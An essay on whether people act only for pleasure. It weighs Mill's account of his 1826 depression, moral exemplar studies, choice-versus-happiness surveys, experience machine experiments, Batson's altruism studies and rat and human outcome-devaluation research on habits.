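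Later research suggests that people do make such mistakes without hypnosis. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. They may have known what they were thinking about, such as the knit or the feel, and still have been wrong about what influenced them.

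The campaigner could be just as mistaken if she says that pleasure has nothing to do with why she goes to the river. She could even overlook some of what she feels now. People sometimes notice that a refrigerator's hum has been bothering them only when it stops. Similarly, she might feel a faint pleasure at the thought of the river and not notice it until it was gone.

Mill wanted *practised* self-observation, but practice might not solve the problem. In his rhyming experiments, Ach found that well-trained psychologists were not especially useful subjects, because the method required people who didn't know its purpose and didn't speculate about it. Someone who has spent years thinking about motives is likely to observe them with a theory in mind, as Mill certainly did.

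### Mill's winter of depression

When Mill was fifteen, he read Bentham and decided to become "a reformer of the world". He was happy for several years and thought his happiness was secure, because there would always be more progress to make. In the fifth chapter of his *Autobiography* (1873), he describes how this ended in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty. He was already in a dull mood and couldn't enjoy anything. He asked himself whether it would be "a great joy and happiness" if all the reforms he hoped for could happen at that moment, and he realized that it would not.

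John Stuart Mill felt that he had nothing left to live for. His favourite books no longer moved him, and music, which he had loved since childhood, gave him no relief. He came to believe that his love of mankind and of excellence "had worn itself out". He compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder but no sail, because he had no real desire for the ends he had been trained to pursue.

But he went on with his usual occupations "mechanically, by the mere force of habit", and even wrote and gave several speeches at a debating society. He had no idea how well they went. Of his four years of speaking there, this was the only one he remembered next to nothing about.

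Mill's activity continued after both the pleasure and the desire had gone, and he explained this by habit, as he later did in *Utilitarianism*. The episode may support his theory less than it first appears to, because what survived seems to have been a routine. Mill says that he had been so drilled in a certain kind of mental exercise that he could still do it when "all the spirit had gone out of it". He doesn't say that he still meant to reform the world. Instead, he asked how he could ever again be interested in the means when the end had "ceased to charm".

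The moral hero in Mill's *Logic* remains committed to an end that no longer pleases him, whereas the young Mill continued the activities that served his end after losing his commitment to it. His case is therefore good evidence that habit can keep someone busy without enjoyment, but weak evidence that habit can sustain a purpose.

Mill asked whether the reforms would make him happy, not whether they would be good for other people. When the answer was no, he felt he had nothing left to live for. Inferential hedonism would predict this reaction from someone who wanted reform only for the happiness he expected from it. But Mill was already unable to enjoy anything when he asked the question, so his "No!" may have been a symptom of his depression rather than a discovery about what he had always wanted.

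Mill also seems to have kept some concern for others. He calls his dejection egotistical, but he says that the destiny of mankind was always in his thoughts. He worried that if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, life might lose its pleasures because there would be nothing left to struggle for. A person who cared only about his own feelings would have worried about this only as a clue to his own prospects. By Mill's later definition, this concern could still count as desire, because the thought of a joyless future for humanity pained him.

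He also looked for relief in books, poetry and music, so he still wanted to escape pain even though pleasure had gone. He doesn't say whether this wish helped to keep him at work.

### What his recovery suggests

After a few months Mill happened to read the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, and was moved to tears by a passage in which Marmontel, still a boy, loses his father and resolves to be everything to his family. Mill was relieved to find that he could still feel, and his depression began to lift. He gradually came to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, and found some excitement in working for his opinions and for the public good. He relapsed several times, sometimes for months, and later found great help in Wordsworth's poems.

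Mill's feeling came back before his enthusiasm for reform did, which suggests that he needed feeling to sustain his purpose. This fits reinforcement hedonism better than it fits his theory that a purpose can become independent of pleasure. A defender of Mill could fairly reply that his purpose was not yet confirmed when he was twenty.

Mill's attempts to reason himself out of the depression had failed. He was convinced that caring about the good of mankind was one of the surest sources of happiness, but he wrote that knowing a feeling would make him happy "did not give me the feeling". People apparently can't start to care about something just by seeing that caring would be pleasant. This supports Mill's view that association forms desires. It also explains why he came to think that education should cultivate feelings as well as the power of analysis, which he blamed for wearing his own feelings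 away.

The experience also changed Mill's view of how to be happy. He still believed that happiness was the end of life, but he now thought that people could reach it only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others or an art, pursued "not as a means, but as itself an ideal end". This is close to Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism, and it implies that people can have terminal goals other than their own happiness. In *Utilitarianism* he calls such goals parts of happiness, but the *Autobiography* describes them as "external" to it.

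Mill is an imperfect witness to his own motives. He drafted his *Autobiography* in 1853–54, more than 25 years after his depression and a decade after he had used habit to explain the moral hero in the *Logic*. When he wrote that habit had kept him going, he may have been fitting an old memory to his theory. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the book "notoriously guarded" and notes that Mill removed emotional passages about his father when he revised it. Mill also admits that he could hardly remember the speeches that are the best evidence of what he did without pleasure.

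### People known for their commitments

Mill had been a reformer for only about five years when he lost heart. For *Some Do Care* (1992), the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon studied people who had kept up moral commitments for much longer. They asked scholars and religious thinkers with a range of political views to help define a moral exemplar and to suggest names. The criteria included a lasting commitment to moral ideals, a willingness to risk one's own interests for them, humility, and a tendency to inspire other people. Colby and Damon then interviewed 23 Americans at length about their lives. Some had fought for civil rights, and others had spent years helping the poor.

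The exemplars were very certain about what they had to do. They generally didn't say they had weighed the costs, and many denied that they had been brave, because they felt they had no real choice. Most also denied that they had sacrificed themselves. They saw no deep conflict between what they wanted for themselves and what they did for others. They tended to be hopeful and to enjoy their work, even when it was hard. Their moral reasoning was not unusually sophisticated, and many got ordinary scores on a standard test that asks people to discuss moral dilemmas.

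The interviewees' certainty fits Mill's description of people who act without thinking of pleasure, but because they enjoyed their work, they are poor evidence that anyone can do without pleasure. On the whole they resemble Aristotle's virtuous person more than Kant's grieving man. Their cheerfulness in interviews is consistent with two explanations. A hedonist will say that the enjoyment kept them going, and Butler would say that they enjoyed the work because they already cared about the people they were helping.

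Colby and Damon had no comparison group, so they couldn't show that these qualities were unusual. Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer included one in *Moral Personality of Brave and Caring Exemplars* (2007). They recruited 50 Canadians who had received national awards, half for risking their lives to save someone and half for long service to others. They matched the award winners with 50 people of similar age, sex, ethnic background and education. Everyone filled in personality questionnaires, listed personal goals and told the story of their life in an interview.

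The award-winners' life stories contained more about getting things done and being close to other people. They more often described good coming out of bad events and remembered more supportive relationships in childhood. Those who won awards for caring are a better comparison with Mill's person of fixed purpose than those honored for a rescue, which may be over in minutes.

Frimer, Walker and colleagues returned to the caring group in *The Integration of Agency and Communion in Moral Personality* (2011). They compared how often 25 award-winners and 25 matched people connected personal ambition with concern for others. The award-winners did so more often, a pattern the researchers called enlightened self-interest. This doesn't show that the award-winners were after pleasure, because the researchers measured ambition for achievement and influence, and someone can want influence in order to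 help people. The result does help explain why exemplars don't feel that they are sacrificing themselves.

None of these studies tested whether the exemplars would have carried on if the enjoyment had stopped, and the way the researchers chose them makes this hard to find out. People who lost heart and gave up early were unlikely to be nominated or win an award. Someone who cared for a difficult relative for twenty years without enjoying it might not have inspired anyone to put them forward. Award-winners may also remember their lives more happily because they have been honoured. People also expect a modest person to deny having made a sacrifice.

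Researchers could learn more by recruiting people when they first join a cause and asking them every week how they feel about it, including whether they look forward to the work and whether they like the thought of it succeeding. After several years, the researchers could see what happened to those who had stopped enjoying it. They would need to interview the people who left as well as those who stayed.

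## Choice studies: do people choose what they expect to enjoy?

Interviews couldn't separate the moral exemplars' commitment from their enjoyment. Economists have tried to separate choice from expected enjoyment by describing two options and asking people which they would choose and which would make them happier. If people aim only at their own pleasure, the two answers should match, apart from mistakes.

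### Two questions about one choice

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One of its thirteen scenarios offered two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. The first paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 and allowed about six.

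On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time. When they didn't match, they mostly differed in the same direction, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. Among the Cornell students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but chose the one with more money, and only 1% did the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, just 5% gave conflicting answers. Conflicts were most common over careers, where 35% expected to be happier following their interests but chose a more practical path, and 3% did the opposite.

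The researchers also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Once they had allowed for the student's own happiness, a sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. Happiness mattered far more than any of these. It explained 38% of the variation in choices by itself, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. But happiness predicted choices between careers less well than choices between fruits. In the career scenario, it explained 24% of the variation by itself, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

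The survey gives little support to a hedonist who puts the conflicts down to error or weak will. Only 7% of the students said that any conflict in their answers was a mistake, and the main results held when the researchers excluded people who would have liked themselves to choose differently. The conflicts also appeared whether the survey asked about happiness in life as a whole or in the few minutes after choosing (22% of answers in both versions), so they are hard to explain by saying that the practical career brings happiness later or that choosing it brings immediate relief. A better objection is that asking people both questions encourages them to give different answers. This explains some of the gap between choice and expected happiness but not most of it, since the average gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4 when separate groups answered one question each.

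Two of the scenarios come close to Mill's concerns. One offered a choice between an easier life with more money and a life of sacrifice that would bring influence and fame after death. In Denver, only 2% chose fame while expecting it to make them less happy, whereas 14% thought fame would make them happier but chose the money. Sidgwick's seekers of posthumous fame may exist, but they seem to be rare. The other scenario offered a choice between going to a concert and doing the right thing. Seven per cent would have done the right thing even though they expected to be less happy, as Mill's person of confirmed virtue might. But 12% would have gone to the concert even though they thought doing the right thing would make them happier.

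### A choice with consequences

Respondents' answers in these surveys had no consequences for them, so the same economists studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). American medical students rank the hospital training programmes (residencies) where they would like to spend the next three to seven years. A computer then matches students with programmes, using a procedure that gives students good reason to rank them honestly. Shortly after the ranking deadline, 561 students reported their top four choices and rated each for expected happiness and for features such as prestige and location.

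The researchers compared every pair of programmes on a student's list. In 52% of pairs, students expected to be happier from day to day at the programme they had ranked higher. They expected to be equally happy at both in 27% of pairs, and less happy at the higher-ranked one in 21%. Since residencies are gruelling, a hedonist would want to count later happiness as well. The researchers also asked students how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their career, the rest of it, and retirement. They combined these forecasts using the weights that best predicted the students' choices, and the combined forecast was still higher for the lower-ranked programme in 28% of pairs.

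Some of these conflicts may be noise, because it is hard to predict how happy you will be at seventy. But noise wouldn't explain why particular features counted for more in the choice than in the forecasts. Prestige strongly predicted which programme students chose, but had no detectable link to how happy they expected to be there after controlling for the other features. The wishes of a student's partner also counted for much more in the choice than in the forecasts. If students gave way only to avoid years of resentment at home, they should have expected to be less happy at the programme their partner disliked.

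### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

Even when people choose what they think will make them happiest, happiness may not be their aim. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015), in *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, point out that someone may want a thing for itself and also believe that getting it will make them happy. For example, the campaigner expected to enjoy the work in her early years, but she may have chosen it for the river's sake.

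Adler and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including happiness in the descriptions. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives such as one in which you feel satisfied but don't have enough money to get by and one in which you have enough money but don't feel satisfied. About 60% chose the happier or more satisfied life. The answers depended heavily on what the other life offered. In Britain, 77% chose satisfaction over a successful career, but only 31% chose it over good health.

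Perhaps people didn't believe that anyone could be ill and satisfied. The researchers also wrote longer descriptions, including one of Justin, who has a painful chronic disease but is cheerful by temperament, and Michael, who is healthy but grumpy. With descriptions like these, more people chose happiness over health, though they were still a minority in Britain. So disbelief probably explains only part of the preference for health.

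In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) later asked 4,000 people to choose between health and happiness. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. People may better understand the value of what they already have, or they may just prefer what is familiar. The same uncertainty affects the most famous thought experiment about pleasure.

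### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, first in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). You could feel as though you were writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, and in the later version you wouldn't remember having plugged in. Other people could use the machines too, so you wouldn't need to stay behind to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

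Nozick wanted to show that how our lives feel to us isn't all that matters to our well-being. His example of the experience machine also bears on motives, because someone who wanted only pleasure, and believed the machine would provide more of it, ought to plug in. Most people say they wouldn't. When Weijers put the scenario to first-year students, 66 of 79 preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013).

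Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused the machine showed signs of not accepting the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, and a philosopher in a different survey wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Anyone studying well-being has to set these answers aside, because the question is which life would be better for the person who lives it. But they are relevant to psychological hedonism, because someone who turns down a lifetime of bliss because of her husband and son appears to want something besides bliss.

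### Already in the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in a black jacket comes to your door one Saturday, apologizes, and explains that because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in Nozick's machine and could choose to be unplugged. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most of them should choose to leave. When one group was told that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 wanted to be unplugged. But a person can value reality a good deal and still not want to live in prison. The encyclopedia gives the 13% figure without mentioning the prison, which exaggerates the reversal. In a fairer version, De Brigard said only that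 life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% preferred to stay in the machine.

De Brigard concluded that people have a status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. They want to stay where they think or imagine they are, whether in reality or in the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also considers risk aversion and discusses people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

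Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking whether a stranger called Boris should connect to an experience machine. Boris had spent half his life in one and had most of his best experiences there. This time 55% chose the machine, so support for reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version. Intermediate versions show how much each of Weijers's changes contributed. About 16 points came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and another 12 from Boris's divided past. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real, but on these figures it isn't the main reason people refuse the machine.

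Preferring the status quo may not always be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that people want to keep the relationships they already have, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, treats this as a possible rational explanation of De Brigard's results. Asking about Boris makes sense if we want an impartial view of well-being, but his case is less useful for finding out what motivates people, because someone might recommend the machine to a stranger and be unwilling to use it herself.

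These surveys weaken Nozick's argument considerably, because people can refuse the machine without caring much about reality itself. They do less to help psychological hedonism, because a woman who refuses because she prefers the life she already has is still giving up greater pleasure. The hedonist has to add that the thought of plugging in distresses her and that she refuses in order to avoid that distress. This is probably true of some people, but nobody has shown that it is true of most of those who refuse.

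The philosopher Matthew Silverstein offers a different defence, arguing that people prefer reality because pleasure shaped all their desires. But pleasure would then be the cause of the preference rather than what people are aiming at.

A simpler test compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. A pure hedonist should have no preference between them. When Rowland (2017) asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90% chose the real one. He didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, so we can't tell how strongly they felt. Still, if they had been indifferent, we would expect a more even split. Some may have chosen the real life because it does more good for others, but a pure hedonist wouldn't prefer it for that reason.

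### Taking someone else's shocks

The social psychologist Daniel Batson tested people's motives by giving them a chance to help someone who seemed to be suffering. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he asks whether we can care about another person's welfare "as an ultimate goal". His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that we can when we feel empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy or compassion for someone in need. The obvious hedonist alternative is that we help to end the unpleasant experience of watching someone suffer.

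Batson and his colleagues reported their best-known test in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). They had 44 female students watch another young woman, "Elaine", who was apparently receiving a series of electric shocks but was in fact acting. Each student could then take the remaining shocks in her place.

To influence empathy, the experimenters first showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some students that if they didn't help, they would see only the first two of ten trials, and told the others that they would have to watch all ten.

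A student who only wants to end her own distress can either help or leave. If leaving is easy, she should usually leave, since that spares her the shocks. But leaving doesn't help Elaine, so a student who wants Elaine's suffering to stop should help whether or not leaving is easy. The test therefore depends on the students who felt strong empathy and could easily leave.

| Empathy | Escape | Students who offered to help |
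|---|---|---|
| Low | Difficult | 64% |
| Low | Easy | 18% |
| High | Difficult | 82% |
| High | Easy | 91% |

Only 18% of the students with little empathy stayed to help when they could leave, as the hedonist would expect. Among those with more empathy, 91% stayed. With only 11 students in each group, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

A 1983 study described by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong compared people who felt mainly distress with people who felt mainly empathy. When participants knew they would have to keep watching, the distressed ones were more likely to help. It seems that people sometimes help others to relieve their own feelings, but that this isn't the only reason they help.

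### Other things the helpers might have wanted

A student who felt for Elaine might have expected to keep thinking about her even after leaving the room, in which case only helping would have brought relief. Two later experiments varied how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Those who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected this to be easy.

They might also have been avoiding guilt. In-Mind's *Altruism* raises this possibility even for soldiers who throw themselves on grenades. Batson's group tested it by giving some people an excuse not to help. They were told that most of those asked before them had refused, which is similar to telling the campaigner that people who quit don't feel bad for long. The excuse made people with little empathy much less likely to help, but it had little effect on those with more. If guilt had been their main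 motive, the excuse should have had a larger effect on them.

A subtler suggestion is that empathic people look forward to sharing the victim's relief. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), Batson and his colleagues told people that a woman in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having improved, then offered them news of her. If empathy makes people seek joy, those who feel it should be keener to hear the news when it is likely to be good. The results didn't follow this pattern. In another experiment, some people knew they would never find out whether their help had worked, and those results didn't fit the theory either.

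In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) found the evidence for their hypothesis impressive. In 1997 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues disagreed, arguing that we feel empathy for people in whom we see something of ourselves, so that in helping them we are partly helping ourselves. This is a natural worry about the 1981 experiment, because the students who felt more empathy had just learned from questionnaires how much they had in common with Elaine. But even if Cialdini is right, hedonism doesn't follow. A student who took the shocks because she saw herself in Elaine may have been less altruistic than Batson thought without seeking pleasure.

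Batson ruled out one expected benefit at a time, so a hedonist can always propose another, or suggest that different people were after different benefits. These replies become less plausible with each proposed benefit that fails to explain the results. It is harder for the experiments to rule out the influence of pleasure or displeasure in a *present* thought. Students who felt for Elaine may have found the idea of leaving her there unpleasant in itself, whatever they expected to feel later. Carruthers would say that they decided to help on the basis of this feeling, and Mill could agree.

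### From a choice to a fixed purpose

The experiments are strongest as evidence against the view that people aim only at pleasures they expect to have. They are weaker evidence about Mill's person of confirmed virtue, whose feelings have faded. Batson's students acted within minutes, while their sympathy was fresh, so their behavior shows at most that people can *desire* something other than their own pleasure, whereas Mill had conceded only that people can *will* it.

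The surveys have a different limitation, since people can say they would do the right thing without having to give up the concert. If the campaigner told an economist that stopping would make her happier but that she would choose to go on, she would be one of a sizeable minority. Her answer still wouldn't establish whether she would turn up in February.

The medical students come closest to having a fixed purpose, because they actually committed themselves to years of hard work, and some chose a programme where they expected to be less happy. But the researchers questioned them before the work began, so the study can't show whether they kept pursuing their purpose if they stopped enjoying it.

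## Learning experiments: does action continue when the reward loses its value?

In outcome devaluation experiments, psychologists train a rat to work for food pellets, make the food unwanted, and check whether the rat goes on working. Nobody can do a similar experiment on young doctors by making them stop enjoying medicine to see which of them carry on.

### One rat and one lever

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test around 1980. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain how it works. A typical experiment has three stages:

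1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets, and the experimenter then makes it sick with lithium chloride. It soon stops wanting the pellets.
3. The experimenter puts the rat back with the lever and counts how often it presses. No pellets arrive.

The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat might stop because it had just discovered that the lever now brought something disgusting. Without pellets, the rat has only its earlier learning to go on. Rats press less anyway once food stops coming, so the experimenter also needs a comparison, such as a second action that used to earn a food the rat still likes.

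If the rat presses much less for the spoiled food, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now repulsive. Psychologists call this kind of action goal-directed. If the rat presses just as hard for food it would refuse to eat, the present value of the food can't be controlling what it does. The usual explanation is that the rat has formed a stimulus-response habit, in which past rewards strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the lever now triggers the movement.

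An action can be goal-directed whether or not its goal is pleasure. A rat that stops pressing might have wanted the food itself or the pleasure of eating it, and the test would come out the same either way.

After moderate training, rats generally press a lever less for food that has lost its value to them. In 1982 Adams reported that after much longer training they kept pressing. This looks like the change Mill described, in which people first act for a pleasure and later act from habit.

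### Long training without habit

Many experiments, however, found no habit even after extensive practice, as Eder and Dignath (2019) note in their review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. In a classic example, experimenters gave rats long training on two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then paired one of the foods with a toxin. The rats then worked less for that food but no less for the other, so they still knew which action produced which food.

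The rats in such experiments often don't stop pressing completely, and some researchers have taken the remaining presses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath suggest that the rats may instead be checking whether the action still produces nothing, or may still like the food somewhat.

Habits seem to form more easily when the animal has only one action to perform, and when food becomes available after unpredictable intervals. With these intervals, pressing faster earns hardly any more food, so the animal has less chance to notice how its pressing affects what it gets. But even these conditions don't reliably produce habits.

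### Finding out that a reward has changed

A rat may also keep pressing for food because it hasn't yet found out that it wouldn't enjoy eating it. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine made this idea the basis of a theory about what pleasure is for.

Garson describes one of Dickinson's experiments. A rat drank sugar water and became sick some hours later. From then on, sugar water would make it feel sick immediately, but the rat had no way of knowing this and still sought it out. When it tasted the drink again, it felt sick and quickly lost interest.

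Dickinson and Balleine think that behaviour depends on two systems. One consists of goals and beliefs about how to achieve them, and the other of reflexes and learned responses, which are closely tied to what the body needs. An animal with goals could easily pursue something harmful, so its bodily needs must have some influence on its goals. On their theory, they have this influence through pleasure and displeasure. The rat's body had already developed an aversion to sugar water, but its goal changed only when it felt the nausea.

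Changes in hunger and thirst have similar effects. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, similarly found that making rats thirstier led them to work harder for a drink only if they had already had that drink when very thirsty.

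These results make the devaluation test harder to interpret. A rat that keeps pressing for food when it isn't hungry may be pursuing a goal whose value is out of date, rather than acting from habit.

Garson uses the theory to support reinforcement hedonism, the view that pleasure maintains desires but need not be their target. The rat seems to want sugar water, not pleasure, and a feeling then changes the strength of that desire.

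Garson admits that an inferential hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the target, can explain the experiment just as well. On this view, the rat wanted pleasure, expected the drink to provide it, and learned otherwise. He therefore relies on other reasons for rejecting inferential hedonism, chiefly Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument, so the weaknesses of that argument also weaken his case for reinforcement hedonism.

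Evidence that pleasure can change a goal also doesn't show that nothing else can maintain one. Garson calls this probably the strongest objection to his view, and says he has no argument that rules out another mechanism. The experiments also concern food and drink, where we would most expect bodily feelings to matter.

Still, the theory suggests an explanation of the campaigner's persistence that Mill didn't consider. If goals change only when people experience the outcome, hers may have lasted because the river has never been clean while she has worked on it. She might one day stand beside the clean river, feel nothing, and lose interest in rivers. But Garson thinks that merely imagining success can reinforce a desire, so years of imagining a clean river without pleasure might weaken hers. We can't learn from the rat experiments whether imagination has this effect.

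### From rats to people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) adapted the test for people in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Their 32 volunteers fasted for at least six hours and then lay in a brain scanner. When one abstract pattern appeared on the screen, pressing a particular button sometimes earned an M&M. When another pattern appeared, pressing a different button sometimes earned a corn chip. Half the volunteers trained for 16 minutes on one day, while the others trained for six times as long over three days.

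The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test in which they earned nothing. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. This was the first experiment to show people becoming less sensitive to the value of a reward through practice alone.

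Other researchers have had great difficulty repeating it. De Wit and colleagues reported five failures, two of them in experiments that used the same task. In another of the five, 74 students avoided electric shocks to their wrists by pressing a left or right foot pedal, depending on which side of the screen a square appeared. Some students practised twice on each side and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes and told the students they would get no more shocks on that side. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the useless pedal, but the extra practice didn't make this more likely.

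Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, tried again with 306 people in four laboratories and found no significant difference between those trained for one day and those trained for three. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, tested 123 people in a scanner, in case the unusual surroundings had helped to produce the original result. They also found no effect of longer training.

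### Habits after a single day?

On average, people in these larger experiments pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, which suggests that they were pursuing a goal. But Pool and colleagues found that a minority of individuals accounted for most of the change. They judged that 212 people had adjusted their behaviour little or not at all, and that only 94 had clearly adjusted it. The unresponsive group included 68% of those who had trained for one day and 71% of those who had trained for three.

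They suggested that the task might produce habits too quickly. If most people are already acting from habit after one day, two more days can't make much difference. They also found that longer training did seem to produce habits in people who reported little anxiety and worry. Such people may be more willing to go into a scanner, which might explain why the 2009 experiment worked. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and Gera and colleagues found only a weak trend in the same direction.

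Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that most of these people pressed because they still wanted the snack, not out of habit. The participants knew that nobody would make them eat it during the test, and they could have it later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

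There is evidence that being able to use a reward later matters. Smokers who have just had a cigarette will still work for more, presumably because they know they will want another one soon. Eder and Dignath also describe an experiment in which people pressed keys to earn lemonades, and pressed more for a lemonade when they saw its symbol. The experimenters then made one of the lemonades taste bad. Its symbol no longer increased pressing when people had to drink their earnings right after each round. When they could take the bottles home, the effect disappeared at first but then came back.

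To make the devaluation more effective, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. After one or three days of training, a message announced a crisis and said that one of the two would now reduce their earnings, so the students had no sensible reason to collect it for later.

Most of the students responded much less for the outcome that now cost them money, and the amount of training did not significantly affect how much they cut back. A statistical sorting like the one Pool and colleagues had used put 36 students in the less responsive group, though most of them still cut back somewhat. That group included 44% of the students who had trained for one day and only 23% of those who had trained for three. If the training had built habits, we would expect the share to be larger after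 three days.

The researchers also checked whether people who kept pressing still liked what they were pressing for, which shouldn't matter if the pressing is a stimulus-response habit. In their own experiment, students who still rated the devalued outcome favourably tended to change their behaviour least. When they reanalysed the two large snack experiments, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to keep pressing for it. How much their hunger had fallen made no difference.

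These relationships were fairly weak, at 0.32 for the money experiment and 0.20 and 0.28 for the others, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Ineffective devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but the figures don't show that it explains all of them. People's ratings of how much they like a snack are imprecise, which would make a strong relationship look weaker.

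The comparison between money and snacks is imperfect because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues didn't include a group that worked for snacks, and they changed both the reward and how they devalued it. Reading that gold now loses you money may encourage you to think about what you are doing in a way that eating too many corn chips doesn't. Even so, their explanation is more convincing than the idea that people form a full-strength habit in 15 minutes. They also found that the sorting method could be badly misleading. Some students who never pressed for the devalued outcome counted as unresponsive because they had hardly pressed for anything.

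Researchers can also test for habits by weakening the connection between the action and the reward, instead of spoiling the reward, so that pressing no longer makes much difference to what people get. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that this didn't reveal habits after three days of training either. It also cites earlier evidence that several weeks of training don't produce much more habitual behaviour than a few days.

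Researchers disagree somewhat about this. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports inducing habits in people with a new procedure. It argues that everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, whereas laboratory experiments compress the practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar place.

### No time to think

People form habits in the laboratory, but these are much easier to see when people have no time to override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Hardwick and others in which people learned which response to make to each of four signals. Some practised in one session and others over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People who had practised longer gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had to answer very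 quickly.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports similar results from people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were biased towards the familiar set when they answered after about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

Ach's rhyming experiments had already shown that practice can interfere with an intention. The newer experiments also compare different amounts of practice and show how briefly the habit prevails. They help explain the disappointing results with snacks and money, too. People in the snack and money experiments could press whenever they liked, so they may have had habits but overridden them.

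### Can a purpose be this kind of habit?

A person with a fixed purpose has plenty of time to think, and the campaigner has had twenty years. If practised responses lose most of their influence within three seconds, it is hard to see how one could keep her campaigning through a wet February. Laboratory habits are only a few days old, though, and habits formed over years may be much stronger.

A stimulus-response habit connects a particular cue with a particular response. Such a habit can explain why Mill's absent-minded walker ends up at his old front door, but it can't explain why the campaigner asked the farmer for a way round the flood, because no familiar cue had ever triggered that response. When the official monitor made her samples worthless, she stopped taking them, as a rat stops pressing a lever for spoiled food.

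A habit that doesn't depend on its immediate result can still be part of a larger activity that has a goal. Eder and Dignath imagine a man called Tom who has a beer every day after work. He no longer drinks it for the taste, and coming home is enough to send him to the fridge. But he has the beer as part of a relaxing evening, which he does want. The campaigner's walk to the river in May was probably like this. She set off without thinking, but she was still taking samples to win a court case.

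This gives habit a sensible role, but a smaller one than Mill wanted. He said that a purpose is itself a habit of willing, which the learning experiments make hard to believe if habits of willing work like the habits psychologists measure. Mill could appeal instead to a more general habit of putting the river first, but none of these experiments tested that, so he would need other evidence that repetition can produce it.

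The experiments don't show that purposes need pleasure, either. When lithium chloride makes a rat sick, the pellets lose their value and eating them stops being pleasant at the same time. To find out what motivates the campaigner, we would have to change one without the other. For example, the river might recover by itself while she still enjoys the meetings, or it might stay filthy while she no longer gets any pleasure from the work, from success or from thinking about either.

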